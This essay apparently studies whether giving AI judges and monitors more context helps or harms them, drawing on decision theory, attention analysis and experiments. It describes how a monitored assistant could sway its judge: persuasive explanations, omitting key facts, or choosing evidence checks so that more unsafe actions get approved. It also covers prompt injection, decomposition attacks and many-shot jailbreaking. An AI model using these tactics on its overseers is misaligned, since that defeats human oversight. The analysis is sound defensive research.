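# Does more context make AI judges more robust or more manipulable?

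## What an AI judge reads, and the two claims about giving it more

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on other text or on actions. Companies and researchers use judges because language models now write and do far more than people have time to check. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges and of their uses in security, describes judging as a function, $R = P_\theta(X, C)$. The model $P_\theta$ takes the material under evaluation, $X$, along with instructions, criteria, examples or history, $C$, and returns a result, $R$, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written reason. The survey uses "context" only for $C$. Here it means everything the judge reads when it makes a verdict, both $X$ and $C$, because a misleading sentence can appear in either.

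AI judges have different names depending on what they do. A grader scores the quality or correctness of an answer. A monitor reads what an AI system did and flags harmful behaviour. A guardrail, usually a small model trained for the purpose, labels prompts or replies safe or unsafe, and some guardrails read both sides of a conversation. People who build any of these judges must decide how much material to give them, and they disagree about whether more material makes the verdicts harder or easier to manipulate.

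For example, a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to free up space in a project, and the assistant proposes a command that deletes a folder named `old_results`. An AI judge must allow or block the command before it runs.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another. A deletion that follows the link can empty a folder that the command never names, so someone who reads only the command may have no way to foresee the loss.

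### What the judge might read, and who wrote it

In the deletion case a designer could put any of the following in front of the judge.

| Material | In the deletion case | Who controls the words |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Do not permanently delete files that the user did not name" | The company that runs the judge, or the user's employer |
| The user's request | "Free up some space in this project" | The user |
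| The action | The command that deletes `old_results` | The assistant |
| The assistant's explanation | "These are temporary files, and the user has approved similar clean-ups" | The assistant |
| Tool results | A listing of the folder, a text file inside it, a web page about disk space | Whoever wrote the file or the page, possibly a stranger |
| Earlier verdicts | Eleven "allow" decisions from the same session | The judge, on actions that the assistant chose |
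| The rest of the session | Three hours of edits, tests and chat | Everyone above, mixed together |

AI judges in use see different parts of this list, depending on who built the check. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) points out that general-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a list of criteria or a reference answer. The standard templates have no slot for the policy the judged system was supposed to follow or the tools it called.

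The authorship column is easy to neglect because the judge receives all the text as one long string. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, keep track of authorship by representing each message as a triple of sender, receiver and content. A monitor's "view" is whatever part of the record of messages it gets to read. They study two ways for a hostile party to get into that record. A hostile user may split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, which they call a decomposition attack. Or an outsider may use prompt injection, planting an instruction in an email, a file or a web page that the assistant later opens, so that the assistant follows it as if the user had given it.

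The assistant controls both the command and the explanation, but it is much freer in what it writes in the explanation. A deletion command has to delete something to be useful to anyone who wants the deletion, while a sentence about why the deletion is fine isn't constrained in this way.

### Tokens, attention and learning from examples

A language model reads text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Some windows now hold a million tokens, or around 750,000 words, so the entire session in the deletion case would fit easily. Because of how attention works, a passage that fits in the window may still have little effect on the verdict.

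Attention is the step in which the model weighs the parts of its input. At the point where it is about to produce its verdict, the model gives every token $t$ a relevance score $s_t$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_k}}$$

The attention weights over all $N$ tokens add up to one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a budget of one that more positions share as the input grows. Suppose a single token carries the decisive fact and scores 5 points above every other token. Among 100 tokens it gets about 60% of the weight. Among 10,000 it gets about 1.5% with the same lead, and it would need a lead of about 9.6 points to keep its 60%. The lead needed to keep a given share grows with the logarithm of $N$, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. A longer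 input also makes it more likely that some irrelevant token will score high by chance.

This is a simplification, since a real model repeats the step many times in parallel "heads" and successive layers, but measurements show a similar effect. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document, out of up to 10,000 in its input, that answers a question. At one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% with about 45,000 tokens of documents to 0.2% with about a million. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so part of the failure came after the evidence had been located. Rescaling the scores for length and letting the model attend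 to fewer documents at once raised accuracy from 0.2% to 20.0%, level with a conventional search method. The problem is therefore partly fixable, at least in a search model with 0.6 billion parameters, though judges are mostly larger and do a different job.

Dilution means that the decisive evidence makes up a smaller share of the input as other text is added. One way it could spoil a verdict is through the judge's attention.

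The other mechanism that matters for judges is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input with no change to its trained parameters. Designers of judges routinely use this by giving a grader a few graded answers, each called a "shot", so that it applies the same standard to the next one. Examples can have this effect even when they aren't labeled as examples. The record of eleven approvals in a row in a session may also act as eleven demonstrations of approving. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a model's input with dozens or hundreds of examples of compliance, exploits the same ability.

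### Robust, manipulable, context-sensitive

A verdict is robust if it stays the same when only material irrelevant to the right answer changes. A judge that blocks the deletion of `old_results` should still block it after someone pastes a weather report into the session.

A judge is manipulable if an interested party can change its verdict without changing the facts being judged. The assistant's explanation does not change what is in the folder, so if a more confident explanation changes the verdict from "block" to "allow", the assistant has manipulated the judge, whether or not the assistant can be said to have intentions.

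Context-sensitivity is how often a judge's verdict changes when relevant information is added. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, measure it by running a judge $f$ on each of $M$ cases twice, once with the bare case $x_i$ and once with extra information $c_i$, and counting the flips:

$$\mathrm{Sens} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \oplus c_i) \neq f(x_i)\}$$

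In their tests, $c_i$ was a short explanation of a term that the judge probably did not know, such as recent slang. The explanation gives the judge a better chance of finding the correct label without changing what that label is. The formula counts a flip from right to wrong the same as a flip from wrong to right, so they also track accuracy.

Robustness alone does not make a judge useful. A judge that answers "block" whatever it reads is perfectly robust and impossible to manipulate, but its context-sensitivity is zero. It stops every harmless deletion along with every harmful one, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless items, is 50%, the same as guessing. A useful judge has to change its verdict when it learns something relevant, and a manipulator exploits that same responsiveness. Alloula and colleagues found that the judges that flipped most often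 on relevant information also tended to flip most often on irrelevant information. The irrelevant text did little damage to overall accuracy in their tests, but they still warn that a more adaptable judge is more exposed to incorrect information.

A judge can also be robust and still be manipulated by omission. Suppose the assistant has seen that `old_results` contains the only copy of a year's measurements but leaves that out of its report, and the judge approves. The verdict may be entirely robust by the definition above, because no irrelevant material swayed the judge, but an interested party still got the verdict it wanted by choosing what the judge would see.

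### The two claims

The case for showing a judge more rests on the idea that manipulation works by hiding the surrounding facts, so a fuller view defeats it. Kumar and colleagues give perhaps the clearest example. Someone asked an AI system what it typically costs to build a second storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages, then answered that they didn't give enough information to say. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the reply alone three times, and each time it found no fault, which is understandable because the reply was fluent and careful and did not guess. When they showed the same judge the passages as well, it flagged the reply immediately, because one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

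If `old_results` holds scratch files in one project and irreplaceable data in another, the same command could delete either. A judge that reads only the command has to give both cases the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. A more capable judge helps only to the extent that it can guess from general knowledge what the folder probably contains. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge priced at 10 to 17 times the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source of information. The same problem arises with other actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code to a repository, which can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as one whose parts achieve a harmful goal together, though no part achieves it separately. The attack succeeds because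 each request passes when read alone, so a judge that sees one request at a time misses it.

The opposing claim is that each added passage can mislead the judge, distract it or bury the evidence. The assistant's explanation may be false. A text file may contain a planted sentence addressed to the judge. In a record of three unremarkable hours, the judge may give little attention to the one line that matters. Even accurate, well-meant text can do harm. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to check summaries of news articles. Giving it the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. A reference can mislead the judge because a good summary can differ from it without being wrong.

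Companies differ on how much context to give the judge. The judge in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does not see the assistant's prose or the tool results, so that the assistant cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reads the assistant's visible updates and relevant tool outputs.

On a charitable reading, the two claims are compatible. People who favour showing the judge more need not claim that all text improves a verdict, and those who favour showing it less accept that a judge without the facts will miss things. They disagree about what to do when useful and risky text arrive together. For example, the tool result that lists the contents of `old_results` may also include a text file written by a stranger, and a designer who wants the judge to see the listing has to decide what to do about the file. The right choice depends on the empirical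 question of whether judges can tell the two apart and give less credence to text from a source with an interest in the outcome.

### Three meanings of "more context"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which covers three different changes to what the judge reads.

More context can mean more length, as when someone adds fifty pages of accurate, harmless and irrelevant test logs to the deletion case. Extra length normally dilutes the relevant text, but length and dilution may have different effects. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails, separates the two with a control that repeats the harmful passage as the input grows, so that the passage isn't diluted. In that control, attention to the harmful text was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

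More context can mean more relevant evidence. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any such work is present and tells the judge the result. This adds only a line or two, but it can decide the case. The result also has good provenance (where a text came from and who could have written it), because the software ran the check and did not rely on the assistant's account.

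More context can also mean more text written by an interested party, such as a paragraph from the assistant on why the deletion is safe. Even if that paragraph is short and true, someone with a stake in the verdict now influences what the judge reads.

Experiments on AI judges are easiest to compare when grouped by what they add to the judge's context. Some add evidence that bears on the verdict. Some add harmless filler, which increases length without changing the evidence or who wrote it. Others add repeated examples or earlier verdicts, which create a pattern the judge might copy and may contain no new facts. Others add things an interested party would write, such as arguments, earlier scores or remarks about what depends on the decision. Long conversations and agent records from actual use are the most realistic material, but they change all of these at once. When a judge does worse on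 them, we can't tell from the drop alone whether length, missing evidence or persuasion caused it.

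## What theory says about extra information

For an ideal Bayesian reader, free information never lowers the expected quality of a decision. Such a reader gives every possibility a probability, revises the probabilities by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives, and picks the act with the highest expected value. The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about free information in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 paper, and Frank Ramsey had it in an unpublished note.

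The judge has to allow or block the deletion of `old_results`. Suppose 30% of folders like this one hold irreplaceable data and the rest hold scratch files, and a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With no other information, the judge should allow the deletion, and it will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose it gets a free listing of the folder, which shows dated measurement files in 80% of irreplaceable folders and 10% of scratch folders. If such files appear, the probability that the data is irreplaceable rises to 77%, so the judge blocks. If they don't, it falls to about 9%, and the judge allows. It is now right 87% of the time. With a much vaguer listing, which shows such files in 40% of irreplaceable folders and 30% of scratch folders, the judge would allow the deletion either way and would still be right 70% of the time.

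Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a compact version of the proof. Let $e_k$ be the possible results of looking and $V(a \mid e_k)$ the expected value of act $a$ given result $e_k$. Then

$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,V(a \mid e_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a V(a \mid e_k).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, when one act has to serve for every result. The right side is the value of seeing the result first and then choosing the best act for it. The inequality holds because the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima.

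The guarantee holds only on average. In the worked example, 7% of all cases are scratch folders that happen to contain measurement files, and in those cases the listing changes a correct verdict to a wrong one.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared sources of evidence. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone who sees the first can match any expected loss that someone who sees the second can achieve. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever a random process that makes no further use of the truth could produce the second source from the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the intuition that an observer with the better signal can always throw information away. An ideal judge with the full session could ignore everything except the command, so the full session is at least as good as the command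 alone. Often, though, neither source can be produced from the other in this way, and which one is better can depend on the decision. This is probably true of the user's request and the tool results.

### Where the guarantee fails

Good's proof is valid, so a counterexample has to break one of its premises. Some of those premises look fragile for an AI judge.

Getting the information must not use up time, money or anything else the reader cares about, and it must not change the facts on which the decision depends. In Schwarz's simplest counterexample, a person choosing between a crime novel and a biography is better off not reading the plot summary first, because it would spoil the novel. A similar premise fails when an assistant behaves differently because a judge will read its explanation.

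The reader must also revise its probabilities by Bayes's rule, and be certain in advance that it will. And it needs to know exactly which evidence it has received. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, shows why with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance fixes the position only to within one step on either side. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Before the glance, each bet is worth only 50 cents, so the reader should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the bet on "even" seems to be worth 67 cents, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so a reader who takes a free and accurate glance loses 60 cents every time.

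Philosophers dispute whether a glance works like this, but Ahmed and Salow need only show that the answer isn't obvious. If a language model takes in a long record imprecisely, with no reliable sign of how imprecisely, it may be more like the person looking at the clock than like Good's reader. *Can free evidence be bad?* adds that the theorem does not hold for readers with imprecise probabilities, such as "somewhere between 20% and 40%", under the plausible existing decision theories for such readers.

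### A ceiling on accuracy

Good's theorem gives no numbers for a particular judge. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gets some from a classical inequality. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of what the judge reads in harmful cases and $P_0$ its distribution in harmless ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if harmful and harmless cases look exactly alike to the judge and 1 if they never look alike. For every judge, whatever its capability, balanced accuracy satisfies

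$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the judge approves. The judge is right on harmless cases with probability $P_0(A)$ and on harmful cases with probability $1 - P_1(A)$. The average of these probabilities is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12[P_0(A) - P_1(A)]$, and the bracketed difference is at most TV by definition. A judge reaches the ceiling by approving exactly the inputs that are more likely in harmless cases than in harmful ones. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised judge is a mixture of deterministic ones.

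Suppose a judge reads only an AI system's reply, and the reply contains a warning sign in 60% of harmful cases and 40% of harmless ones, with no other difference. TV is 0.2, so the ceiling is 60%. If the judge also reads the user's request, and the request and reply together contain a warning sign in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, TV is 0.8 and the ceiling rises to 90%. A better model that read only the reply would still be limited to 60%.

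Extra text cannot lower this ceiling. Every set of replies corresponds to a set of request-and-reply pairs, so any distinction a judge can draw from replies alone is still available when it also sees the requests. This holds even when the extra text comes from an interested party. If the assistant writes equally reassuring explanations for safe and unsafe deletions, the explanations add nothing to TV, and a judge that knows this can ignore them.

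Length alone doesn't raise the ceiling on a judge's accuracy either. Xu builds cases in which an assistant may have leaked one customer's data to another. The test draws two values from the same pool, such as two delivery addresses, and a fair coin decides which one belongs to the customer. The assistant then states an address. This is a leak if the address isn't the customer's, but the transcripts have the same distribution either way, so TV is 0 and every judge has 50% accuracy. Adding dozens of turns unrelated to the coin toss leaves TV at 0. Adding one line that gives the customer's address on file raises it to 1.

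When a judge falls short of perfect accuracy, Xu splits the shortfall into three parts:

$$1-\mathrm{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}-\mathrm{BA}\right)}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ is the part of the difference that the judge's background knowledge lets it detect. A judge that scores 70% where TV is 0.8 falls 30 points short of a perfect score. Ten of those points are out of reach for any judge with that input. If the judge doesn't know what the company's internal account codes look like, $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ might be only 0.6, which accounts for another ten. The last ten are lost because the judge didn't use signal that it could have used. Showing it more of the record raises the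 ceiling, and explaining the codes supplies the missing knowledge, but neither necessarily makes the judge use more of the signal available to it. In Xu's tests, language models left much of the available signal unused even where a 20-line program reached the ceiling.

### More to compare, more false alarms

The ceiling describes the best possible judge. With a cruder one, extra material can do real damage, and Xu has a theorem about that as well. A monitor runs the same request twice, changing only the other customer's data between the runs, and blocks if the two replies differ. A reply has several parts, which Xu calls channels, such as the stated address and a detail mentioned in passing. If there is a leak, it appears in channel $j$ with probability $p_j$. Channel $j$ also varies between runs for innocent reasons, with probability $q_j$. When the monitor compares the channels in a set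 $S$,

$$\mathrm{BA}(S) = \tfrac12\left(1 + P_S\,\beta_S\right), \qquad P_S = \sum_{j\in S} p_j, \qquad \beta_S = \prod_{j\in S}(1-q_j).$$

$P_S$ is the chance that a leak appears in one of the channels being compared, and $\beta_S$ is the chance that a harmless pair of replies raises no alarm. Adding a channel raises $P_S$ if the channel can carry a leak, and lowers $\beta_S$ if it can vary for harmless reasons.

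Suppose the stated address carries 70% of leaks and varies innocently 5% of the time. Comparing addresses alone gives a balanced accuracy of about 83%. The passing detail carries the other 30% of leaks but varies innocently half the time. A monitor that compares both catches every leak, but its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags) rises from 5% to 52.5%, and balanced accuracy drops to 74%. In general, adding channel $j$ helps only if $p_j(1-q_j)/q_j$ is greater than $P_S$. Here, comparing the detail would help only if it varied innocently less than 30% of the time.

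This gets worse as replies contain more channels. If all the channels are alike and each varies for innocent reasons 10% of the time, the monitor does best when it compares nine or ten of them, whether there are 20 or 200. Its balanced accuracy then falls from about 59% with 20 channels to about 51% with 200.

Good's theorem still holds here, because a Bayesian monitor would read the passing detail and discount it for varying so often. Xu's monitor follows a fixed rule to block on any difference. The theorem also assumes that channels vary independently. An AI judge told to flag anything suspicious in a three-hour session may behave like Xu's monitor, since a longer session contains more harmless oddities to flag.

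### When an interested party chooses the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a case where, unlike in the examples above, someone chooses the evidence to get a particular verdict. A prosecutor who wants convictions faces a perfectly rational court that wants to be right. It is common knowledge that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can't lie, but can design the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness.

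The best investigation for the prosecutor always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and also reports "guilty" for three in seven of the innocent. Among 100 defendants it gives these results:

| | Report of "guilty" | Report of "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is exactly one half, so the court has no reason to prefer either verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it convicts, and it would strictly prefer to if the investigation reported slightly fewer innocent people as guilty. The court therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though it knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Out of 100 defendants, it convicts the 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 who are innocent, so it is right about 70, the same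 number as if it had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

Reading the report leaves the court exactly as accurate as before, which is consistent with Good's theorem, but it raises the number of convictions from 0 to 60. So an interested party can change many of the verdicts of a reader that reasons flawlessly without making it less accurate. A conclusive investigation would have produced 30 convictions and no mistakes.

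The same court looks much better on balanced accuracy. Its score rises from 50% for acquitting everyone to 79%, because it now convicts all the guilty and the measure gives the smaller group equal weight. Someone evaluating an AI judge could see that rise and miss that half the convictions are wrong.

Bayes's rule allows this because it constrains only the average of the court's beliefs. The probability of guilt ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. The prosecutor gains by raising belief just far enough to change the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can generally gain when the reader would not already do what the persuader wants and a small change in belief would not change what the reader does. A judge that blocks above some fixed level of suspicion meets these conditions. Suppose 30% of proposed deletions are safe,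 the judge blocks by default, and the assistant may choose which check to run before asking for approval. If it chooses a check that passes every safe deletion and three in seven unsafe ones, it gets twice as many approvals as it would with a conclusive check, while reporting every result truthfully.

All this assumes that the court sees which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor reports the result honestly. If the court doesn't know how the evidence was selected, it can do worse than with no evidence. Suppose the court believes every report comes from a conclusive test, but the prosecutor has ordered a test that always comes back "guilty". The court convicts all 100 defendants, of whom only 30 are guilty. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by Geanakoplos that traces failures of Good's theorem to faults of this kind, including taking a signal at face value. The court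 has learned only that a test the prosecutor chose came back "guilty", which is much weaker evidence than the same result from a test the court chose.

A court that knows its report may be doctored can protect itself from manipulation by ignoring the report, but it then loses the information in honest reports too. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that sometimes issues an honest report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, and a firm that has to invest without knowing which it has read. The same doubt arises in the courtroom if someone replaces the report with "guilty" in a fraction $t$ of cases. As long as $t$ is below three in seven, the prosecutor can compensate by making the official investigation more discriminating, and still get 60 convictions. Above that level, more than 30 innocent defendants carry a report of "guilty" however good the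 investigation is, so a rational court acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100, as it would be with no report.

A court that could tell the genuine reports from the replaced ones could keep using the genuine ones. For the same reason, it helps to mark where each part of an AI judge's context came from. A tool result with a reliable label can be worth reading even in a session where the same words without a label would not be.

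### Attention in a long input

Language models also fall short of the ideal reader for a more mechanical reason. Softmax, the formula for attention weights, divides a fixed total of attention among all tokens, so adding tokens dilutes the attention on the decisive one. Suppose the decisive token gets 1,000 times the weight of each other token. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets 1,000/(1,000 + 1,000), or 50% of the attention. With 100,000 others, it gets 1,000/(1,000 + 100,000), or about 1%.

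Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that some dilution of this kind is unavoidable. If every score lies between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, then no token among $n$ can get more than

$$\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = M-m,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. They also prove that the scores do stay within fixed limits in any model built from standard layers with a finite vocabulary.

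How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. A weight ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a score gap of 6.9. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two of Google's Gemma models and found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, no token can get more than about 7.5% of the attention among 4,000 tokens, or 0.3% among 100,000. But the gap varied widely between attention heads, and the widest in the smaller model was 14.8, a weight ratio of roughly 2.6 million. A token that scored 14.8 above all the others would get about 96% of a head's attention among 100,000 tokens. For some heads, the effect the theorem describes may therefore appear only at context lengths well beyond those of any model now on sale.

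Designers can also make the attention scores depend on input length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study models that multiply the scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$, as the Qwen family does. With this scaling, a decisive token that gets 1,000 times the weight of each other token in a 1,000-token input gets 100,000 times the weight in a 100,000-token input, so it keeps about half of the attention. Chen and colleagues prove in a simplified model that $\log n$ is the right order of growth. If the factor is too weak, attention evens out over the whole input, and if it is too strong, each token attends only to itself and the layer stops combining information.

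Such scaling helps a lot with simple searches and much less with harder ones. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), a model with logarithmic scaling found a single planted item in 128,000 tokens 98% of the time, compared with 0% without the scaling. It scored 48% when the input contained several similar items and 6% when it had to follow a variable through a series of assignments. Length explains only part of the failure on that last task, because the model scored only 19% on it at 16,000 tokens.

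Similar items are harder to handle than unrelated ones. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the amount of sharpening a model needs depends on how many competitors score close to the top token. In the earlier example, the token with 1,000 times the ordinary weight gets 9% of the attention among ten thousand ordinary tokens, but less than 1% among 100 tokens that score as high as it does. For a judge looking for one destructive command, a hundred commands that closely resemble it could be worse than a very long, unrelated log.

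Other designs avoid softmax's problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the attention pattern can stay the same at any context length.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that, even with ordinary softmax, it may do no harm if the decisive tokens get only a small share of attention. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one from each token. If training has made irrelevant tokens contribute nothing in the directions that matter, the decisive signal is weaker but otherwise intact, and a later normalisation step can restore its size. So a drop in attention, like the one *LongGuard* measured in guardrails, is a possible cause of wrong verdicts, but the verdicts still have to be checked separately.

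### Prompt length and unwanted behaviour

Dilution is about text with no bearing on the case. Other text makes a particular kind of output more likely, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about how much of it an attacker needs. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

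where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, Bayes's rule gives new weights:

$$\frac{w_-}{w_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that would be much likelier from the bad source than from the good one moves the model towards the bad source. The main assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable. However long the text so far, one more sentence from the bad source adds, on average, more than a fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm of the ratio. Wolf and colleagues also assume that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 and 1, and that the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. Then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt of

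$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha + \log\frac1\varepsilon + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\beta$ at 5, the bad source typically has about 2% of the weight after two such sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Making the behaviour rarer gives limited protection, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which puts the guaranteed length at a handful of sentences. These estimates are rough because they had no way to extract the two sources from a real model and used separately tuned models as stand-ins.

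In this theory, context from the designer makes attacks harder. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that when a model starts with instructions to behave well, the prompt length an attacker needs to guarantee bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. Longer instructions therefore delay the failure but never rule it out. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also work against the attacker.

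Applying this to judges takes care, because Wolf and colleagues were writing about models that produce text for users. Treating "approves a harmful action" as the unwanted behaviour requires assuming that the judge contains a source that consistently approves such actions. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a stranger who controls one text file in a session can supply it. If the difference between the sources fades as the text goes on, the required prompt length may grow faster than the formula predicts. Neutral text, which is about equally likely from both sources, barely changes the weights, however long it is.

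### What experiments should find

Dilution and the mixture theorem make different predictions about the same long input. If dilution is the main problem, harmless filler should make a judge miss more harmful items, near misses should have a larger effect than unrelated text, and judges with length-dependent scaling should be less affected. If a judge behaves like Wolf's mixture, filler should have little effect, but a run of earlier approvals should make the next approval more likely, and a run of earlier blocks should make it less likely. Both mechanisms could easily operate in one judge, so an experiment has to vary the input's length and content separately.

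For relevant evidence, experimenters can use Xu's bound as a control by building cases in which TV is 0. If a judge reliably scores above 50% on those cases, something in the test reveals the answer. The prosecutor example shows that accuracy alone can miss the effect of persuasion. Compared with giving the court no evidence, the prosecutor's report raised convictions from 0 to 60 in 100 but left accuracy at 70%. An experiment on persuasion should therefore report approval rates separately for harmful and harmless items, with and without the persuader's text.

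Theory can't predict how large these effects are. Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless sessions for real agents, and it can change, because an attacker who learns what a judge looks for can make harmful sessions look more like harmless ones. There is also no formula for the effect of a tool result that contains the deciding fact, 20,000 tokens of padding and a sentence from a stranger. An ideal reader would do at least as well with that result as without it. A language model may not, depending on how much it discounts the stranger's sentence, which has to be measured.

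## Experiments that add relevant evidence

Relevant evidence improves an AI judge's verdicts if the judge lacks it, can use it and has a clear way to apply it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the evidence often makes little difference. Most of these experiments use honest context, so they measure a judge's accuracy much better than its resistance to manipulation by someone with a stake in the verdict.

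### Words the judge does not know

People keep inventing words after a judge's training ends. Alloula and colleagues give the example of "alky", a word that users might adopt for alcohol to get past a keyword filter. A judge enforcing a ban on talk of alcohol would need someone to explain the word.

One experiment tested whether explanations help judges, using 194 English prompts, 61 unsafe and 133 safe. Annotators had written the prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, which is close to the training cutoff of many judges. Thirteen judges, ranging from a model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each prompt alone, then with a correct explanation, then with an explanation for a different prompt.

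The main score was F1, which combines precision $P$, here the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe prompts that the judge flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is low if either one is low. A judge that flagged all 194 prompts would have perfect recall but a precision of 31%, which gives an F1 of 0.48. The best judge reached about 0.67 without explanations.

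Correct explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS improved by 0.09, while Alibaba's Qwen3 did slightly worse. Some older and smaller models, including Llama 3.1 70B, became competitive with GPT-5.2, so an explanation can partly make up for a weaker judge.

Explanations from the wrong prompt left F1 roughly unchanged for most judges. This is evidence against the idea that any extra text is harmful, but the test was mild. A short, accurate definition of an unrelated slang term is easy to ignore, and nobody chose it to push the verdict in a particular direction.

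Correct explanations did not consistently help judges on a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. About half of these prompts required local knowledge, but the judges probably had much of it already. They kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the prompts whatever Alloula and colleagues added. Verdicts changed about twice as often on the English prompts with new terms. In both sets, they changed more often when a prompt contained words that are rare on the web. This pattern suggests that judges use an explanation mainly when they don't already have a firm interpretation. Word frequency is only a rough guide to what a judge knows, however, because a common word can acquire a new meaning.

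### Rules that conflict with training

Judges can be just as slow to adopt a new rule. Alloula and colleagues first removed the safety policy from the judge's instructions, and average accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points. The judges had evidently learned something close to that policy in training, so measuring their agreement with it couldn't show whether they were reading it in the instructions.

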